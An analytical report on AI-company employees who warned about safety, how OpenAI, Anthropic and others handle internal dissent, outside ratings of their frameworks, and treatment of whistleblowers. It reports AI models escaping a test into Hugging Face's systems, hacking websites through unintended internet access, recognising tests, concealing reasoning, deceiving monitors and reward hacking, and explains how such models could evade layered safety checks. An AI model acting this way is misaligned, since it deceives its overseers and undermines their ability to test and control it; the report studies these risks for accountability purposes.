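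In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said that it had never received anything close to the promised share. When the team asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, managers routinely refused. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but one said it had been there from the start. They all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

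The pledge was vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. A share of 1 or 2 per cent falls short on the first two readings but is compatible with the third. However, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people within a year of announcing it, so the team could not have received a large share in the fourth year.

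Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They preferred rigorous testing of models under development to theoretical work on future ones. The figures for computing power support Leike's complaint about resources and show that the company's public promise did not reliably predict the resources it would provide, but they don't establish which kind of research does more good.

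### Two departures on one Monday

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI. News coverage paired the departures, although their concerns had little in common.

Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his letter to colleagues, which he published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. He also said that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He described no incident and did not claim that Anthropic had rated any risk too low, so it is doubtful whether he gave a dissenting warning. In a footnote, he said that he had described the pressures at the company in more detail in two internal documents, but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

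Later that month Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* recounts. The decision fits what Sharma had said about pressure, but it is weak evidence that he was right, because he had predicted nothing so specific and his complaint was broad enough to fit almost any unwelcome decision.

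Hitzig resigned because OpenAI had started putting advertisements into ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She did not object to advertising itself, but she argued in a *New York Times* essay that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that an advertising business could use this information to manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that later ones would not, because the company was creating a strong financial incentive to override its own rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains that she cited Facebook, which had weakened its early privacy promises, as a precedent.

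OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers and away from sensitive topics. Any user can check the first promise, but the second is harder to check and perhaps to keep. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, questioned how a chatbot could tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. Hitzig gave no date for her warning to come true, so a year in which OpenAI kept its promises would not refute her, but one clear breach would support her. She also suggested alternatives, including using fees from business customers to pay for free accounts, and creating an independent body with real power over the use of people's data. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted her concrete warning with Sharma's vague one, but doubted that anyone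 was listening to it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,300.

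The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is a more modest request than a slowdown. A person could sign without believing that their own employer had done anything wrong. Company founders also signed, so the letter was hardly a dissent from management, and it was really aimed at the US government. It had more than a thousand signatures, but many of the signatories were reacting to the same incident, so the signatures are not all independent evidence.

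In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

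His post described what his colleagues believe, and some of them confirmed it within a day or so. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks wrote posts supporting him, and a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to find one. He leads that research, so his description of its progress is better evidence than his estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction. The Next Web points out that the estimate was personal and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

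The second claim was that the danger is that large. Coxon had less to offer in support of it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared it would cut corners later. His most useful observation was that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, raised the same problem that month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

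If they are right, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time. A safe model is then nearly 5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If the dangerous model recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, it passes 60 per cent of the time, and the safe model is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. An outside tester could measure how often a model recognises a test, so this part of Coxon's warning can be checked, unlike his prediction about the decade.

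Anthropic did not officially respond to the resignation at the time. Four days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do about it.

### Robinson's nuclear comparison

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* at the start of October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this method stops working as AI becomes more capable. As evidence, he cited the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during tests. He wrote that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers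 of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI had already disclosed the failures, so Robinson's facts were not in dispute. The company replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The decision is some evidence of care, although Robinson could reply that a careful company would have waited for the results before planning the launch.

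His comparison has a weak point, because layers of backup help only if they do not share a weakness, and Thiokol's two O-rings did. If an AI company relies on a safety test and on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, a model that recognises tests and disguises its reasoning would get past both. So far, AI researchers know less about how their models fail than engineers know about how pumps and valves fail.

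### The unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most advanced models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical concerns. The first is that developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to win the reward by cheating or getting around its safeguards. The second is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced ones have produced deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described tests in which the systems had become difficult, and at times impossible, to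 control.

The employees disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their reported responses, neither company disputed the technical claims.

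In August, Anthropic had already described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed varying degrees of misalignment, meaning that they did not reliably do what people intended.

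Checking the rest would require access to the models. "Models conceal their reasoning" could mean in one run in ten or one in a million, and in ordinary work or only in tests designed to provoke it. Two dozen sources are far better than one, but some may have been repeating what colleagues told them, and they are a small fraction of the thousands of people the two companies employ. The many outlets that carried the story all relied on Axios, so they added no independent evidence. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. At a hearing, someone could at least ask them how often the models concealed their reasoning and in which tests.

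### What outsiders could check

Sorted by how easily someone outside the company could test them, the warnings look like this:

| Kind of claim | Warning | What an outsider could check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken commitment | Leike, May 2024 | How much computing power his team received | Anonymous sources agree that it was far below the pledge |
| | Hitzig, February 2026 | Whether later advertisements follow OpenAI's published rules | Depends on future versions, and she set no date |
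| Specific system failure | Robinson, October 2026 | Whether OpenAI lost control of its AI in tests | OpenAI had disclosed this itself |
| | Axios' sources, November 2026 | Whether unreleased models hide their reasoning, and how often | Only people with access to the models can tell |
| General prediction | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Whether AI research is speeding up beyond people's control | METR found a speed-up at Anthropic, which is not the same as a loss of control |
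| | Coxon, September 2026 | What his colleagues believe, but not whether they are right | Three colleagues backed his account, and the danger itself remains in dispute |
| | Sharma, February 2026 | Almost nothing without his two confidential documents | Cannot be settled |

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Leike's had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about a million in its first 48 hours. A prediction of everyone's death probably spreads further than a complaint about computer chips because readers need no background to understand it and all of them have a stake in it. But sweeping claims don't always spread the furthest, since Sharma's letter was the vaguest of the three and reached the fewest people.

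Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered most. By September 2026 many Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 64 per cent said building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

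General predictions are also the hardest warnings to act on. OpenAI could have answered Leike by giving his team the chips, and a regulator could hold the company to its advertising rules. Coxon's prediction doesn't specify a model to withdraw or a result that would show that the danger had passed. A company that stopped on its own might also achieve little. If the risk is 10 per cent and one company's withdrawal would lower it to 9.5, the withdrawal is worth half a per cent of the loss. That is still enormous if the loss is human extinction, but the company would make the whole sacrifice while everybody shared the benefit. Only governments could make all the companies slow down together, and that would require an agreement with China. Politicians in both American parties responded to Coxon with alarm, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", but such an agreement is still a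 long way off.

### "Thin" warnings

Critics had complained about a lack of detail well before Coxon. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written in June 2024 about an earlier open letter, found that people who signed such letters rarely connected their fears to particular products or decisions and said little about what safe development would look like in practice.

The same article gave the reply that the signatories' agreements with their employers forbade them to say more. Sharma's footnote is a clear example. The reply is fair, and it means that having little public evidence is a poor sign that there is little private evidence. But people who have not seen the documents still cannot give a warning the weight that the documents might deserve. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy could read Sharma's two papers and say whether they describe a serious problem.

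### Is it marketing?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening people to get rules that suited it. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) similarly called the November report more "FUD", or fear, uncertainty and doubt. Warnings can also help promote a product, since a model that might take over the world must be powerful. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasted the companies' warnings with their plans to release stronger models and sell shares.

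The critics can cite a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. OpenAI released the model that November, after the feared harms had not appeared, according to The Decoder. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, handled the communications. This looks like a false alarm, and it is a reason to be slower to believe the next claim that a model is too dangerous to release. But it is a single case, involving a system far weaker than those of 2026.

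The marketing theory is much less convincing as an account of what employees say. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He, Leike and Robinson all criticised the companies they were leaving. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and stood to gain if it did well, but "we do not yet have a plan" seems unlikely to help sell a product. Albergotti, who has spent years weighing companies' claims, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears either. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and campaigns for regulation, complained in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the AI companies had stalled any meaningful regulation for years. If so, that counts against the idea that they issued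 warnings to bring regulation about.

The theory works best for a company's own announcements about how powerful its models are and worst for admissions that staff cannot control those models, since such admissions could frighten off customers and investors. This does not make the warnings accurate, as Giuliani's case shows.

### The people who choose to worry

People who already fear AI are more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety, so agreement among safety researchers may be due more to who applied than to how dangerous AI is. Leike, Sharma, Robinson, Hubinger and Marks all worked on safety in some form, but Coxon's job was to make models more capable.

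Wider survey evidence gives some support to those who are worried and shows that concern was not confined to safety teams. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was about people losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so neither can be very precise. The survey questions also set no time limit, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

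Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who are certain that AI companies will cause a catastrophe may refuse to work for them, and some of those who become certain resign. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at the companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society. Seven months later, Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, or the two accounts may draw on different acquaintances. An anonymous survey of all staff, with the full spread of answers published, would be better evidence than either account.

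### Are they still lone dissenters?

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the companies were expressing similar fears, so employees who said that AI was advancing dangerously fast were no longer contradicting their bosses. Altman backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits for the whole industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well companies understand their models' behaviour.

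The remaining disagreement is about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", while some of Axios' sources wanted training halted. In August Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. After Anthropic's stock-market debut in the autumn, Amodei argued that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, though he also promised not to speed up without enough confidence that people would stay in control. Employees who think a particular model is too dangerous to train or use still disagree with their company's safety claim.

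The insiders' estimates also differ widely from other people's. Hubinger's figure for the next decade is more than three times the AI specialists' median for 2100 in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the superforecasters' median was lower still. President Trump called the talk of slowing down a "hoax". Support from a chief executive adds less evidence than it seems to, because executives and researchers see the same test results and talk to each other every day.

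### What the companies changed

Employees of AI companies have more power than the engineers at Thiokol did. Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that very few people can do the most advanced research, and that rivals have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep such people.

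The best evidence of insiders' influence is in politics. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees say they helped to move the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was good but that the company's positions depended on how fast it saw the technology advancing. Curi's sources also said that executives were adapting to a public backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable. Because all these pressures favoured the same changes, nobody can say how much the staff contributed. On 1 October, however, OpenAI dismissed three employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

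The evidence that staff brought about the pauses in training is weaker. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan describes the pauses as partly a response to the concern behind the July letter. But both followed incidents in which the companies' models had taken unauthorised actions (Fortune, 2026), and those incidents would have been reason enough to pause. The pauses were also short, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most advanced model.

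Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but the resignation may not have prompted it. The essay shared most of its title with a letter that Anthropic's co-founders had signed in July, so Amodei may have held the view for months. To show that a warning changed a decision, we would need to know what the company intended to do before it heard the warning. A company could provide that evidence by recording its provisional decision, the objections it received and what it changed as a result.

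## How do AI companies review doubts about their own safety claims?

Among the large AI companies, Anthropic comes closest to requiring a record of internal objections. Its rules require that these objections go to the board along with the decision, but not that the company publish them. OpenAI has a standing committee that reviews safety evidence and a separate policy for employees raising concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less about their procedures.

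The published procedures work better for an employee who thinks the company has broken its own rules than for one who thinks it followed them and reached the wrong answer. An investigator can check whether somebody skipped a required test, but judging whether the test was any good takes a specialist. Boisjoly's complaint that the seals might fail was of the second kind, because it was a disagreement about risk.

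### A doubt at OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on how dangerous a new model is. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, evaluators write one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group reviews both, judges how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and it can also decide without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and ask for reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes these rules in a comparison of 12 companies.

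OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although the company may withhold highly sensitive details. The summary would not necessarily show whether any members of the group disagreed.

If the researcher still objects, the next step is the *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) published in revised form on 12 January. An employee can go to a manager, to human resources, compliance or legal, or to an anonymous "Integrity Line" that is open day and night. The policy forbids retaliation and has a separate section on AI safety. OpenAI asks people to report even if they are unsure whether what they saw is misconduct. Under the policy, contractors should normally tell their own employer first, unless the matter is urgent or involves OpenAI's employees.

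At OpenAI, compliance, legal, employee relations and security staff handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may go to the board's Audit Committee. These departments know how to investigate harassment or a falsified record but are less able to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was valid. They would have to pass a researcher's doubt to technical colleagues, who may have approved the model's risk rating. The policy also keeps OpenAI's ban on revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. A researcher may therefore be free to say publicly that a rating is wrong but not to show the result that proves it.

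### A doubt at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) sets out how the company prepares it. Specialists write a draft, and Anthropic asks staff for comments, particularly on weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

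Unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections, a dissenter's objection at Anthropic will therefore reach the top, but the board and the Trust normally see it only after the decision. They have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the danger anyway. The policy also does not require anyone to answer a comment, but at least 200 employees receive the complete report and can see whether it dealt with an objection.

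Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements. Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish anything except confidential details. It receives the report up to a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment, so its view could arrive 37 days after the board received the report.

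An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can use a stronger procedure. They can report anonymously, and to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has to investigate promptly, keep a record and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it rejected. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

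Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves releases under it and can receive complaints about violations. If a complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must sit on the board, but that board member may still be an insider. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes an earlier version of this rule, which sent such complaints to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who was then a board member and is the chief executive's sister.

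### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit, has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. After OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, AIWI noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published theirs.

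In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had a private policy that applied only to its own employees. xAI's safety framework also promises to protect people who report that the company has broken it, including those who warn the government of an imminent threat to public safety. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. If xAI still has no such department, a worried engineer there has no separate team of specialists to consult.

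Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so outsiders cannot tell who would hear an objection. Meta's framework mentions a leadership team, but Stelling and colleagues found that it does not explicitly give anyone the job of challenging that team. Either company may have better procedures that it keeps private.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google DeepMind and Meta |
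|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous route | Yes | Yes, for breaches of its policy | Not public | Not public |
| Recipient outside management | The board's Audit Committee, for some issues | The board and the Trust, for comments on risk reports | Government, for imminent threats | Not public |
| Duty to answer | None announced | Must investigate alleged breaches, but need not answer comments on a rating | Not public | Not public |
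| Power to delay a release | Leadership decides, and the board can reverse it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and the Trust must sometimes approve | Not public | Unnamed bodies at Google DeepMind, a leadership team at Meta |
| Minority view published | No commitment | No commitment for staff, but outside reviewers can publish theirs | No commitment | No commitment |
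| Outcomes of reports published | No | No, though it informally gave METR some information | No | No |

The last row is based on AIWI's December 2025 account. None of these published rules requires a company to delay a release while someone reviews an employee's objection, whereas NASA normally waits for a formal dissent to be reviewed before going ahead.

### How staff opinion enters a safety decision

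Test scores have become less reliable for judging whether a model has reached a danger threshold, because the newest models are too capable for many of the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a capability that would have triggered stricter requirements. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

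One of those assessments was a staff survey, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with a release. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them believed so. Some had at first given a more favourable answer, but changed it when Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant.

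Anthropic had a reason to ask follow-up questions, since people may have had different jobs in mind. But questioning only one side can move the result in only one direction. Suppose five of 16 people say yes and 11 say no, and that a second conversation would change the minds of 40 per cent of each group. About seven people would end up saying yes if the assessors talked to everyone, but only three would if they talked just to the original five. Employees may also feel pressure to withdraw an alarming answer when their employer queries it. It would be fairer to ask all 16 the clarified question in private and publish both sets of answers.

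Averages can also hide disagreement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites an average fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview, a later model. The average would be the same if nine people reported a twofold rise and one reported a 22-fold rise.

Anthropic has since changed its threshold. The company now crosses it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is almost exactly at the doubling mark, but the range around it is wide, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is still partly a matter of opinion. Crossing it would require an outside review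 of any heavily redacted risk report.

Other companies ask staff for early signs of trouble. Stelling and colleagues report that the chip maker NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about them, and that xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments. Such questions are useful because employees can answer them without having to decide whether the company has crossed a threshold that it has a commercial reason to stay below.

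### What the August 2026 risk report shows

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own as "very low", but not negligible. Anthropic's rating was again "very low" in February 2026. Axios reports that on 14 August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

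To support the new rating, Anthropic first argues that its models are probably bad at acting covertly, for example by hiding their reasoning or disguising what they do. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about causes little expected harm, that severe misalignment it has missed is unlikely, and that it would probably catch and contain most of the rest. According to Mowshowitz, these arguments lead to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of allowance for uncertainty.

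Anthropic also concedes that several later steps fail if the first one is false. Mowshowitz thinks the first step is probably true for now, but he objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a covert model might recognise. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one evaluation, Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records. Charnock and colleagues describe a related check, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

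*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) observes that Anthropic set out its case on misalignment more formally than its cases on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons. This helps dissenters, because an employee or an outsider can name the step they reject instead of disputing the whole rating. Mowshowitz, for instance, accepts much of the argument but rejects the claim that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

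The change of rating shows that Anthropic as a company had become less sure, but it shows little about how much its staff disagreed. Nearly everyone might have favoured "low", or "low" might have been a compromise between people who wanted "very low" and people who wanted something higher. A probability from each reviewer would distinguish the two cases, and someone could later score those probabilities against what happened.

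The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to Mowshowitz, the review raises a concern he also has, that developers who know what they will measure may end up training models to do well on that measurement. Claude's reassurance that it is safe would be weak evidence, since a misaligned model could give the same reassurance. Its criticism is more useful, provided people can check it.

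The trial report of October 2025 gave readers a better view of what insiders thought. Anthropic published it with an internal review by two named employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an outside review by METR. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) explains that the internal reviewers' team and METR could read everything cut from the public version and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. Hubinger, who later backed Coxon's warning in public, therefore had an official way to question a safety claim in writing. The current policy does not require Anthropic to publish such an internal review. METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, but the Trust did not use its power to request an outside review.

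The report also corrected an earlier safety claim. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from exchanges with contractors for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. The procedure for reporting breaches suits this kind of problem best, because an employee who noticed it could have pointed to a fault that anyone with access could confirm. Mowshowitz rightly thinks better of Anthropic for disclosing so much that it could have kept quiet, but outsiders who had read the February verdict could not have discovered the mistake themselves.

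### What outside ratings measure

The most detailed outside rating is by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. A company that followed the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54.

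One criterion, "speak-up culture", covers anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI scored 75, and OpenAI scored 25. Most other companies scored 10 or less. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

The researchers scored only the companies' frameworks, so these scores do not show that xAI's employees can speak more freely than OpenAI's. OpenAI lost marks because it promises to protect people from retaliation in its Raising Concerns Policy but not in its framework. xAI gained marks for a promise in its framework, although it had not published the policy behind it. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share its test results. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

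Anthropic had stronger written protection than OpenAI for people who report a breach, but other criteria are closer to what a researcher with a technical doubt needs. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for having a committee that advises on risk, and Anthropic scored 10 per cent. For having someone who can challenge management's decisions, OpenAI scored 50 per cent and Anthropic 25 per cent, and seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less.

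The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, relies on companies' own answers to a questionnaire. In its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025), OpenAI linked to its policy, while Anthropic said its policy was private but it expected to share more soon. Anthropic published the policy a month later. AIWI's rating measures only how much a company discloses, so, as AIWI points out, a company could score highly for publishing figures even if they show retaliation and unhappy whistleblowers.

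### Stronger evidence than a policy

A published policy is weak evidence that a company treats dissenters well, because companies that ignore dissent can publish one too. Suppose that 90 per cent of companies that treat dissenters well have published a policy, and that 60 per cent of those that treat them badly have as well. Someone who thought a company was equally likely to be either kind should then be only 60 per cent confident that it treats dissenters well after seeing its policy. A policy is still useful to employees. According to AIWI, many of them learn too late that their company has a reporting system.

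AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial wrongdoing. In 2021, 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported the problem inside their company. Of the retaliation cases the commission documented, 95 per cent involved people who had reported internally. This is partly because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about, but the figures still show that using an internal channel can expose people to retaliation.

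AIWI suggests that companies track how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and how satisfied the reporters are. A high share of anonymous reports suggests that staff do not trust the company with their names. For doubts about safety claims, it would also help to count how many objections reached decision makers before the decision, how many received a reasoned reply, and how many changed a rating or delayed a release.

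Figures based on only a few reports need careful handling. If 12 people raise concerns and none suffers retaliation, the true rate of retaliation could still be as high as 22 per cent, because a rate that high would produce no cases among 12 people about 5 per cent of the time. Publishing details of so few reports could also identify the people who made them. For information about models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues propose giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders, and the same approach would work for information about dissent.

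Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it follows its policy, but the review covers procedure, not whether the company's judgements were right. A reviewer with the same access could read a sample of the staff comments on a risk report and report publicly how many of them the company had answered. Anthropic's board already receives quarterly updates on reported breaches, so the company could publish annual totals with little extra work.

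## What happens to AI company employees who dissent?

AI companies do not publish figures on what happens to employees who dissent, so outsiders have to judge from individual cases. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, perhaps partly because journalists have followed it closely.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Much of their pay had come as equity, a stake in the company's future profits. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the part they had already earned. When a former employee did not criticise the company, outsiders could not tell whether they had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

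Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, had refused to sign when he left that April. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. By refusing, he risked equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

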